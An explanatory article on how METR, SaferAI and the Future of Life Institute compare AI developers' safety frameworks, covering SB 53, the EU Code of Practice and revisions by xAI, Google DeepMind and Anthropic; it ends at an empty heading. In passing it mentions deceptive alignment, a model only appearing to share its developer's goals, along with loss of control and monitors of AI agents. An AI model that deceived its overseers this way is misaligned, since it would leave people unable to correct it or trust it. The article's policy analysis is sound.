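# How evaluation organizations compare AI developers' safety frameworks

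## What safety frameworks are and who compares them

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models says how it will test them for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what it will do if the results are bad. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025. Several outside organizations now compare these documents, some by listing what they have in common and some by grading them. The comparisons matter more now because California and the European Union have attached legal duties to the frameworks, which began as voluntary statements of intent.

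### What a framework contains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a framework as a corporate policy that outlines a developer's risk management practices and justifies why they keep the risk acceptable. Most developers build theirs around capability thresholds, levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. The reasoning is "if the model can do X, we must have Y in place".

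One example is OpenAI's rule on biology, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces from the second version of OpenAI's framework. A model reaches the level that OpenAI calls "High" when it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what the novice could have managed with the tools available in 2021, such as search engines. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI commits to having appropriate security controls while it is still developing the model, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys it. The next level, "Critical", covers, for instance, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to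 release the model.

Most safeguards either protect the model's weights or limit what users can get out of a deployed model, for example by filtering requests and answers. The weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has a copy of the model. A framework usually also includes halting conditions (circumstances in which the developer will stop deploying or developing a model), a testing schedule, and some explanation of who in the company makes decisions and how the framework will change.

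Developers write safety frameworks in advance so that staff, regulators and the public can examine them before a dangerous model exists, and before the developer has a finished product it badly wants to sell.

The twelve documents differ more than this outline suggests. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, focuses on malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. It leaves out models that replicate themselves because Cohere considers research on that risk still immature.

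### From voluntary promise to legal duty

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, using an idea that the evaluation nonprofit METR had introduced that year. The practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to what are now known as the Seoul commitments. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe what the company would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The text describes these commitments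 as voluntary and contains no penalty for breaking them.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed nor published a framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, so comparisons of frameworks cannot include two of China's best-known developers.

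Developers also keep revising these documents. METR's December 2025 catalogue and the scores from Stelling and colleagues are both based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but a later copy of METR's index lists version 3.4.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a bill called SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten topics, including its thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, its use of outside assessors,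 and the risks from models it runs only internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework and of any other steps it took to fulfil the framework.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, SB 53 carries penalties. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties. The legislature left out the annual third-party audits in an earlier bill that Newsom had vetoed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

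The European route is less direct. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a developer can demonstrate that it meets them by signing and following a Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Signing is optional. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories commit to creating a framework, implementing it and keeping it up to date. They must:

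- define measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards that each tier would call for;
- estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far;
- attach a changelog to every update, saying what changed and why;
- assess at least once a year, once a model is on the market, whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, recording any lapses and the reasons for them;
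- give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it.

Each developer assesses its own conduct in the annual assessment. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists seven of the twelve developers with frameworks as signatories, including xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA are not listed. The Commission starts enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026, after they take effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

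New York and Illinois have since approved laws similar to California's, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The study compares nine bills, laws, codes and proposals up to June 2026, and all nine include a duty to implement a safety framework.

### Why legal weight raises the stakes

SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must address but leaves much of the substance to the developer, so two companies under the same statute can have quite different obligations. Suppose one company writes "we will pause development if our safeguards are inadequate" and another writes "we may consider pausing". If both continue development with inadequate safeguards, the first could be penalized for breaking its commitment, but the second probably could not, because it never committed to pausing. One therefore has to read a developer's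 framework closely to learn what the law requires of it, and compare that framework with others to learn whether the law requires more of that developer than of its rivals.

This also gives developers a reason to write vaguely. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but they argue that frameworks exist to provide this kind of accountability. That seems right in principle, though companies still have a legal reason to be vague. Public comparison gives them a reason to be specific, because it makes vagueness visible and embarrassing. How much this influences developers is uncertain. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers respond to outside ratings mainly where reputation affects their hiring or their relations with regulators. They also caution that it "remains legally unclear" what would count as a violation of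 a framework.

Signatories to the Code must keep their frameworks "state-of-the-art", and developers under SB 53 must describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Both phrases refer to what the rest of the industry does, so a regulator checking whether a developer has fallen behind would naturally start by comparing frameworks side by side.

### The organizations that compare them

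Three organizations do much of this work. METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do and catalogues frameworks without grading them. SaferAI, a French nonprofit where Stelling and her co-authors did their study, grades the text of frameworks against criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades companies on a wide range of safety practices. Only METR regularly tests models. The other two rely on what companies publish and what other people have found to rate companies.

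Frameworks are only part of the Index's evidence. In a sheet on risk governance, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight companies with the EU's Code of Practice. It listed frameworks for five companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) or Alibaba Cloud.

METR and SaferAI also take part in writing safety frameworks. METR has drafted example frameworks and offers to support developers writing their own. SaferAI helped G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, write its framework and later graded it along with the other eleven. Both organizations disclose this work. Readers should treat SaferAI's score for G42 with some care, even though SaferAI publishes the reasoning behind every score. The overlap matters less for METR's catalogue, which contains no grades.

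### Recording a promise, rating it and checking it

These organizations ask different questions about the same sentence in a framework, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. OpenAI's rule on biology shows how the questions differ.

The simplest task is to record which commitments each framework contains. METR's catalogue lists OpenAI among the developers that have capability thresholds and among those that have deployment safeguards, with the relevant passages quoted. On METR's reading, NVIDIA has no capability thresholds. Amazon also appears in both lists, but the passage quoted from its framework commits the company only to "apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. The catalogue does not rate whether OpenAI's or Amazon's commitment is stronger.

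Raters must judge how strong a commitment's wording is. OpenAI's is firm about safeguards, which are "required" before a model over the threshold is deployed. But the rule does not define how much help is "meaningful", or what would show that OpenAI had "sufficiently" reduced the risk. Stelling and colleagues found similar vagueness across the industry, with every developer scoring below 25% on defining how much risk it is willing to accept. They grade whether a developer commits to a practice without assessing how good the practice is, so a developer could score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

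Checking whether OpenAI kept the promise requires a different kind of evidence. An auditor would pick a model and establish which version of the framework applied to it, what OpenAI's tests showed and when, which safeguards were running on the day of release, how well they had held up under attack, and who approved the decision. Most of these records are held by the company. The result could also contradict the rating, because a developer with a thin, vague framework may be careful in practice, and one with an impressive framework may ignore it. Stelling and colleagues concede that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent auditing. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* reports a similar finding from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment for policymakers: developers' implementation can be mixed, and outsiders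 have difficulty verifying their commitments.

Outsiders can sometimes see that a developer has not followed its framework. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish them. It would be harder for outsiders to notice if a team at OpenAI cut a biology test short or put a security control in place a month late.

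## METR's catalogues of common elements

METR's catalogue, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers only what developers have put in writing. METR chooses a list of elements, searches each framework for passages that match them, and quotes those passages under the company's name. For each element, it then counts the frameworks that have at least one matching passage. The method is simple, but it involves more judgment than readers might expect from the counts.

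One entry covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to reveal everything it can do. A tester who puts biology questions to a model that refuses them may conclude that the model is harmless, even though a user could later find a prompt that gets past the refusals. METR explains this problem and quotes seven of the twelve developers on it, with nothing from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI or NVIDIA. Anthropic, for example, tests versions of its models without the safety training and assumes that an attacker might steal the weights. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. METR also quotes the matching rule from the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art".

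### From three frameworks to twelve

METR published the first edition on 29 August 2024, when only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had what it considered detailed frameworks. METR identified eight elements that all three shared and presented them as elaborations of the Seoul commitments. The other thirteen companies that had signed at Seoul had until February 2025 to publish their own frameworks, and could use the document as a guide to writing them.

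Even then, the number of frameworks depended on how the term was defined. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which appeared the following month, counted four. The fourth was probably from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. METR had mentioned Magic's policy only in a footnote, but by March 2025 it was counting that policy too.

In November 2024, METR revised the catalogue. It kept the three companies and the eight elements, but replaced passages from Anthropic's first framework with passages from the one Anthropic adopted in October. It also changed its description of the biological weapons risk. In August, METR had written that language models could give detailed advice on biological weapons but were not substantially more helpful than a search engine. In November, it dropped that comparison and reported that OpenAI had rated two new models a "medium" risk because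 they could help experts with operational planning. By March 2025, METR was quoting OpenAI's view that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

METR originally drew its list of elements from what three frameworks had in common, so all three contained every element. For the March 2025 edition, it counted how many of nine newer frameworks contained each of those elements. It also split the element on halting conditions into one for deployment and one for development, which brought the total to nine elements.

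METR published the latest edition on 9 December 2025. It covers the same twelve developers, uses newer versions of several frameworks, and adds passages from SB 53 and the Code of Practice. METR's publication list, which runs to November 2026, includes no later edition. According to METR's index, Anthropic has since issued five newer versions of the framework quoted in the December edition.

### The nine elements

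The table below gives the number of frameworks, out of twelve, in which METR found each element.

| Element | What METR looks for | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 | 9 |
| Weight security | Measures to keep unauthorized people from getting the model's weights | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and on the model's behavior that prevent misuse of dangerous abilities | 11 | 12 |
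| Halting deployment | A commitment to stop deploying if dangerous abilities emerge before adequate safeguards exist | 8 | 9 |
| Halting development | A commitment to stop developing the model in the same circumstances | 7 | 8 |
| Capability elicitation | An intention to test in a way that brings out the model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | A statement of when and how often the developer will test | 9 | 9 |
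| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of how the company carries out its framework | 10 | 12 |
| Updating | An intention to revise the framework periodically | 12 | 12 |

Deployment safeguards depend on weight security. A company can filter what its servers send out, but the filter can't stop someone who steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Google DeepMind describes its security goals with a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading hacking institutions. In the passages that METR quotes, Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for a model that gives significant help with weapons of mass destruction. It recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of its AI researchers, but adds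 that the whole field would have to adopt that level together.

METR separates the conditions for halting deployment from those for halting development because they guard against different risks. Stopping deployment keeps a dangerous model away from users, while stopping development matters when the company cannot protect the weights from theft or when training itself is dangerous. METR's example of the latter is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. METR thinks developers may be able to catch this only during training. G42's framework makes the same distinction, restricting deployment if G42 cannot achieve the necessary deployment safeguards and pausing further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security.

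Naver, Amazon and xAI are missing from METR's list of developers with conditions for halting development, Magic and NVIDIA are missing from the list for halting deployment, and Cohere is missing from both.

Developers have very different ideas of when to test, as the passages that METR collects under evaluation timing show:

- Anthropic conducts a comprehensive assessment when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it assessed that way. That means either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that allows for better algorithms, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.
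- Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.
- Magic will add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its framework once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.
- G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores worse on public benchmarks than another organization's model that evaluators have already placed definitively below it.

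These four rules carry equal weight in the counts. Under accountability, Anthropic's plan for a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures also counts the same as xAI's practice of naming "risk owners".

### Which dangers the frameworks cover

METR also records each framework's threat models, which are the ways a developer thinks its models could cause severe harm. The entries below are from the March 2025 edition, sorted here under the three threats that METR found most common.

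| Developer | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Persuasion, autonomous replication |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deceptive alignment |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Autonomous replication |
| Naver | Yes | – | – | Loss of control |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | – |
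| G42 | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Cohere | – | – | – | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs, insecure code |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | – | Loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | – | Persuasion and manipulation, unlawful discrimination |

Eleven of the twelve address weapons of mass destruction in some form, and nine address cyberattacks. Only six treat automated AI research as a threat in its own right. The concern is that a model able to do its developer's research could make AI advance faster than people can oversee it. Meta instead describes automated research as something that could enhance a model's other abilities. At the time, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability it needed to investigate further before setting a threshold. By December, OpenAI had moved autonomous replication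 (a model copying itself and covering its own costs) to a list of research topics, and Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation.

Thresholds listed under the same heading can differ considerably. Among the cyber thresholds that METR quotes in December, Amazon's covers a model that would let someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. One of Meta's covers a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish, cheaply or quickly. One of Magic's tests is whether the model reduces an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. A model could plausibly cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others, so two developers could test the same model and correctly report different results under their own frameworks.

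### Company text beside the law

The main addition in the December 2025 version is legal text. For each element, METR prints the relevant part of the Code of Practice and, where it found one, of SB 53. Some of the duties in these texts cover matters that the frameworks barely specify. Under the Code, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

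The two regimes differ on halting. Under the Code, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The closest provision METR found in SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, but does not say that the developer must stop. METR quotes no SB 53 text on halting development, capability elicitation or automated AI research. Based on the passages METR selected, the statute does not require a developer to write a commitment to pause.

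This layout lets readers make comparisons that METR leaves to them. Three of the four developers with no condition for halting development (Amazon, Cohere and xAI) have signed the Code's safety chapter, which contains such a condition. A regulator might reasonably ask about this apparent gap, but it does not show that the three are breaking the Code, because METR warns that it may have overlooked a passage, that a rule may not apply to a company or may not yet be in force, and that a company may keep separate documents on how it complies.

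### What readers gain from it

The quotations make METR's catalogue easy to check. For example, METR counts NVIDIA as having a condition for halting development based on one sentence about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". A reader who thinks this is too weak to count can subtract one from the total, which would be much harder if METR had published only the totals.

The catalogue has also given the field some of its vocabulary. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, cites it for the umbrella term "frontier safety policies", which he uses because companies, regulators and researchers all have different names for these documents. Pistillo, who works at the evaluation organization Apollo Research, also describes the limit of a shared vocabulary, reporting complaints that frameworks differ too much to compare. He proposes that standards bodies agree on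 a list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills that make up a dangerous ability, and that every developer use this list in place of its own thresholds. A catalogue can show that such a common scale is missing, but METR would have to do much more than quote the frameworks to create one.

The catalogue is perhaps most useful for showing what the frameworks omit. All twelve developers signed the Seoul commitments, which call for both thresholds and halting conditions. On METR's reading, however, the frameworks from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, and four developers' frameworks do not say when they would stop development. Someone reading a single framework could easily miss these omissions because nothing in the text marks them. METR's conclusion that "nearly every policy" describes capability thresholds is generous, since three of the twelve do not.

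### How the choice of elements shapes the result

METR took its elements from the three earliest frameworks and then looked for them in the other nine, so the number of elements found in a later framework measures how closely it resembles the first three. The December catalogue lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft under all nine elements and Cohere under only four. But Cohere's framework is mainly about risks to its business customers, and many of the elements make little sense for a document of that kind. METR did not publish a ranking of companies by number of elements, and its method does not support one.

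The choice also means that METR's catalogues leave out any practice that the first three developers all neglected. The clearest example is a statement of how much risk a developer will accept. SaferAI's researchers found every developer weak on this, but METR has no element for it and notes only that there is no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk is. A catalogue of common elements tends to miss failings that the whole industry shares, because no framework contains a passage that would suggest the element.

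The elements also lack sharp rules for what counts as a match. Between March and December, METR added five entries to its counts. Two were for xAI, which had replaced its draft framework with a revised one. The other three were for Cohere's deployment safeguards and NVIDIA's halting condition and accountability measures, but METR's index from that December shows no update to either company's framework. Unless the index missed a revision, METR read the same text twice and reached different conclusions. The rise from ten to twelve frameworks with accountability measures is therefore weak evidence that developers became more accountable.

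A steady total can also hide changes. METR counted nine developers for evaluation timing in both March and December, but the nine it quotes in December include Meta instead of xAI. This isn't a serious fault, since anyone who sorts prose into categories will change their mind about borderline cases, and METR prints the evidence. But the counts probably have an error of one or two in either direction, which is as large as most of the changes between editions.

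### Companies that published nothing

The catalogue leaves out developers without a framework, so publishing nothing doesn't affect its counts, even though publishing a thin framework lowers them.

The size of the effect depends on which companies one thinks the catalogue should cover. Eight of the twelve frameworks, or two thirds, contain a condition for halting development, but eight is only 40% of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments. On the same basis, the figure for accountability falls from 100% to 60%. These lower figures are slightly unfair to IBM and Samsung, which have related documents that METR does not count. They are accurate enough for the six signatories that METR's index lists without a framework: Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute.

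Even a count of twenty developers is too small to show how the world's developers handle severe risks, since it leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba. Pistillo reports that seventeen Chinese developers signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments in 2024, agreeing to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to manage risk throughout a system's life. METR catalogues individual companies' frameworks, so its tables don't include this joint pledge. A reader who knows only the catalogue could see that Chinese developers lack such frameworks and wrongly conclude that they have promised nothing.

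The index, which is on METR's website alongside the catalogue, lists the signatories that failed to publish a safety framework.

### METR's part in the practice it catalogues

METR helped invent the type of safety framework it catalogues. It had already been consulting with several parties about such policies when it set out the idea publicly in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It predicted that widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* credits METR with a "crucial role" in popularizing the concept and notes that METR recommended five main components for a framework before reviewing what existing frameworks had in common.

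Much of the agreement between the twelve companies' frameworks probably comes from shared instructions. METR had recommended a structure, Anthropic had adopted the idea, and governments at Seoul had then secured promises about thresholds, safeguards and halting from all the companies that went on to publish. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that capability thresholds and halting conditions are sensible than it would be if the companies had independently concluded that they needed them. Elicitation is the least common of the nine elements and does not appear in the four Seoul commitments that METR quotes, which fits this explanation. But this is only weak support, because halting development does appear in those commitments and is nearly as rare.

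METR continues to advise the companies it catalogues. It has reviewed risk reports for Anthropic and stress-tested the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. METR describes its example frameworks, including one for developers whose systems are not yet at the frontier, as "illustrative only" and says they are not recommendations. It also says that listing a company's framework in its index is not an endorsement of the contents, and that it hopes the index will encourage comparison and criticism.

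METR arguably has an interest in frameworks looking like a success, since their spread is partly its own achievement, and the generous summary in the December edition is consistent with that. But METR also published a table showing that five of the companies say nothing about eliciting their models' full abilities, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were trying to flatter them. Its interest is more likely to have influenced which elements it thought to look for. An organization that had never proposed such a policy might have started from a different list.

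### Lists by government and industry

The British government started from a different list, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which sets out nine safety practices. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the document shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive and detailed list of safety practices up to that time, and discusses how specific legislation, regulation and voluntary standards should be about each practice. The department asked for more on thresholds than METR's element does. According to Pistillo, who quotes the document, it recommends defining thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one, a standard that few of the thresholds in METR's catalogue would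 meet.

Comparing companies against a list of desirable practices can also reveal practices that no company follows. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* reports that researchers did a quick comparison of this kind before the Bletchley summit, checking company statements against 42 safety practices. But somebody has to decide which practices are desirable, and companies can dispute the list. METR avoids most of that dispute by using the developers' own words.

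The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, describes a framework as specifying thresholds, safety evaluations and mitigation strategies before a model exists, which would let developers address safety problems "in a principled and coherent way". This list overlaps heavily with METR's elements, as one would expect when both describe the same few early documents. But the Forum represents companies that write frameworks, so its brief is closer to a statement of what developers think they should be asked for.

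In a later publication, the Frontier Model Forum cites the existence of twelve frameworks as evidence of a "growing industry consensus on responsible development practices". METR's counts support the narrower claim that all twelve companies agree they should publish a framework, update it, apply some safeguards to deployed models and put somebody in charge. Only nine specify how capable a model must be to become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and only eight specify when they would stop developing it.

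## Comparing successive versions of a framework

A catalogue entry or a score describes a framework at one point in time. To learn whether a developer now promises more or less than it did a year ago, an evaluator has to apply the same criteria to two versions of its framework and note which promises became stronger and which became weaker.

Stelling and colleagues designed their study so that successive versions of a framework can be compared. They score each version from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, using a fixed method. The series is still short, and SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, can't extend it because they also counted model cards and research papers. But xAI and Google DeepMind both replaced their frameworks during the study, which gave the researchers two pairs of old and new versions to compare.

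### xAI: "would" becomes "may"

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and replaced it in August. In the draft, as Stelling and colleagues report, xAI committed to having external red teams (people who attack a system to find its weak points) test its safeguards. In August it wrote only that it "may" give such teams, or government agencies, unredacted versions of what it publishes. Reading a fuller report is a long way short of attacking the safeguard it describes. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately", and this became "we may notify".

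The researchers lowered xAI's scores on outside verification of deployment safeguards, outside replication of tests, involvement of external auditors, escalation procedures, and information sharing with outside bodies. They also list the change from "qualified" red teams to "vetted and qualified" ones as a weakening, but this smaller point is less convincing because a company may have good reason to vet people before showing them how its safeguards work.

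The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed in August. xAI had released Grok 4 in July, and Stelling and colleagues note that the model's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds. The timing warrants an explanation, and they found no clear one, but it doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them. Although the February text was only a draft, it was the only framework the public had when Grok 4 came out.

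METR's catalogue gives a different impression of the same revision. METR found two elements in the August version that it had not found in the draft, and it still counted xAI among the developers with capability thresholds. Both readings can be right, because xAI covered more topics, which raises a count of elements, while promising less about some of them.

### Google DeepMind: vaguer thresholds and unnamed councils

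Stelling and colleagues found more varied differences between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. The quotations are the ones they reproduce.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Criteria with lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Four kinds of evidence, including misuse incidents and continued testing | "Post-market monitoring" | Monitoring whether safeguards still work |
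| The written case that a model is safe | "Will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring whether safeguards still work |
| Weapons threshold | Mentions "dual-use scientific protocols" and a self-replicating agent | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | Threshold definition, risk tolerance |
| Cyber threshold | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition | Threshold definition, risk tolerance |
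| AI research threshold | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" | Threshold definition, risk tolerance |
| Competitors | No provision | Marginal risk relative to competitors can justify deployment | Risk tolerance |
| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" | Advisory and challenge functions |

The change to the AI research threshold is important because it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the threshold has been met. Version 2.0 used 2020–2024 as the baseline, so an outsider could at least try to estimate whether progress had doubled since then. Version 3.0 lets Google DeepMind choose the historical period used for comparison.

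The provision on competitors rests on the idea of marginal risk. If a rival already sells a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, a second one may add little danger. That reasoning is sensible for one company on one occasion, but if every company adopts it, each can point to the others, and the least careful developer sets the standard. Stelling and colleagues found related wording elsewhere. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario, and Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's counterargument that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

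The researchers list only the changes that lowered a score and don't give the size of each drop, so the list is a poor guide to whether version 3.0 is worse overall. Adding harmful manipulation also made Google DeepMind the only developer to address all four risk areas that the researchers suggest. Even after the revision, it scored 50% on monitoring whether safeguards still work, and the researchers called its wording the most explicit of the twelve.

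### Anthropic removes its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model needed level 3 security that Anthropic could not yet provide, the company would not train any model that was equally or more capable. It would monitor models during training and, if one became as capable as the first, "pause training until" the security was in place and sufficient.

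Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of its researchers or that doubles the pace of AI progress:

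- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

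Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind. It writes that in other cases it "would strongly consider pausing". This is discretionary wording, which leaves the developer free not to act, and SaferAI marks it down.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the new version as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. They add that the company has not weakened any safeguard already in operation.

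### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons the same day. Its central argument in the policy is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If careful developers pause while others continue, the company argues, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

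Anthropic also argues that it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed its thresholds. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials end. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

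Anthropic lost some trust by making the change. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some no longer trust any developer's promises. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, anticipates this reaction in his personal defense of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He replies that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

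He is right that version 2.2 had such a clause, in a footnote. But Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the commitment before it needed the exception. Karnofsky refers to "implied" commitments to pause, but the sentence about pausing training in version 2.2 was explicit.

Williams and Freund worried instead that a report admitting high risk and then justifying deployment would attract much less attention than a real pause, which would have signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious. They also worried that other developers may copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. On balance they still prefer the new version, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Chris Painter of METR, who reviewed an early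 draft, took the change as a sign that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), which relays his comments to TIME.

Because Anthropic published its reasons, outsiders can test them, and one looks weaker than the rest. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that RAND's level 5 security is "currently not possible" as evidence that later safeguards may be beyond any single company. But the standard Anthropic moved from its own commitments to its industry recommendations is level 4. The example has some relevance, because Anthropic warned in version 2.2 that something higher might be necessary. However, in that version, nine months earlier, Anthropic also called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

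### The claim that four developers retreated

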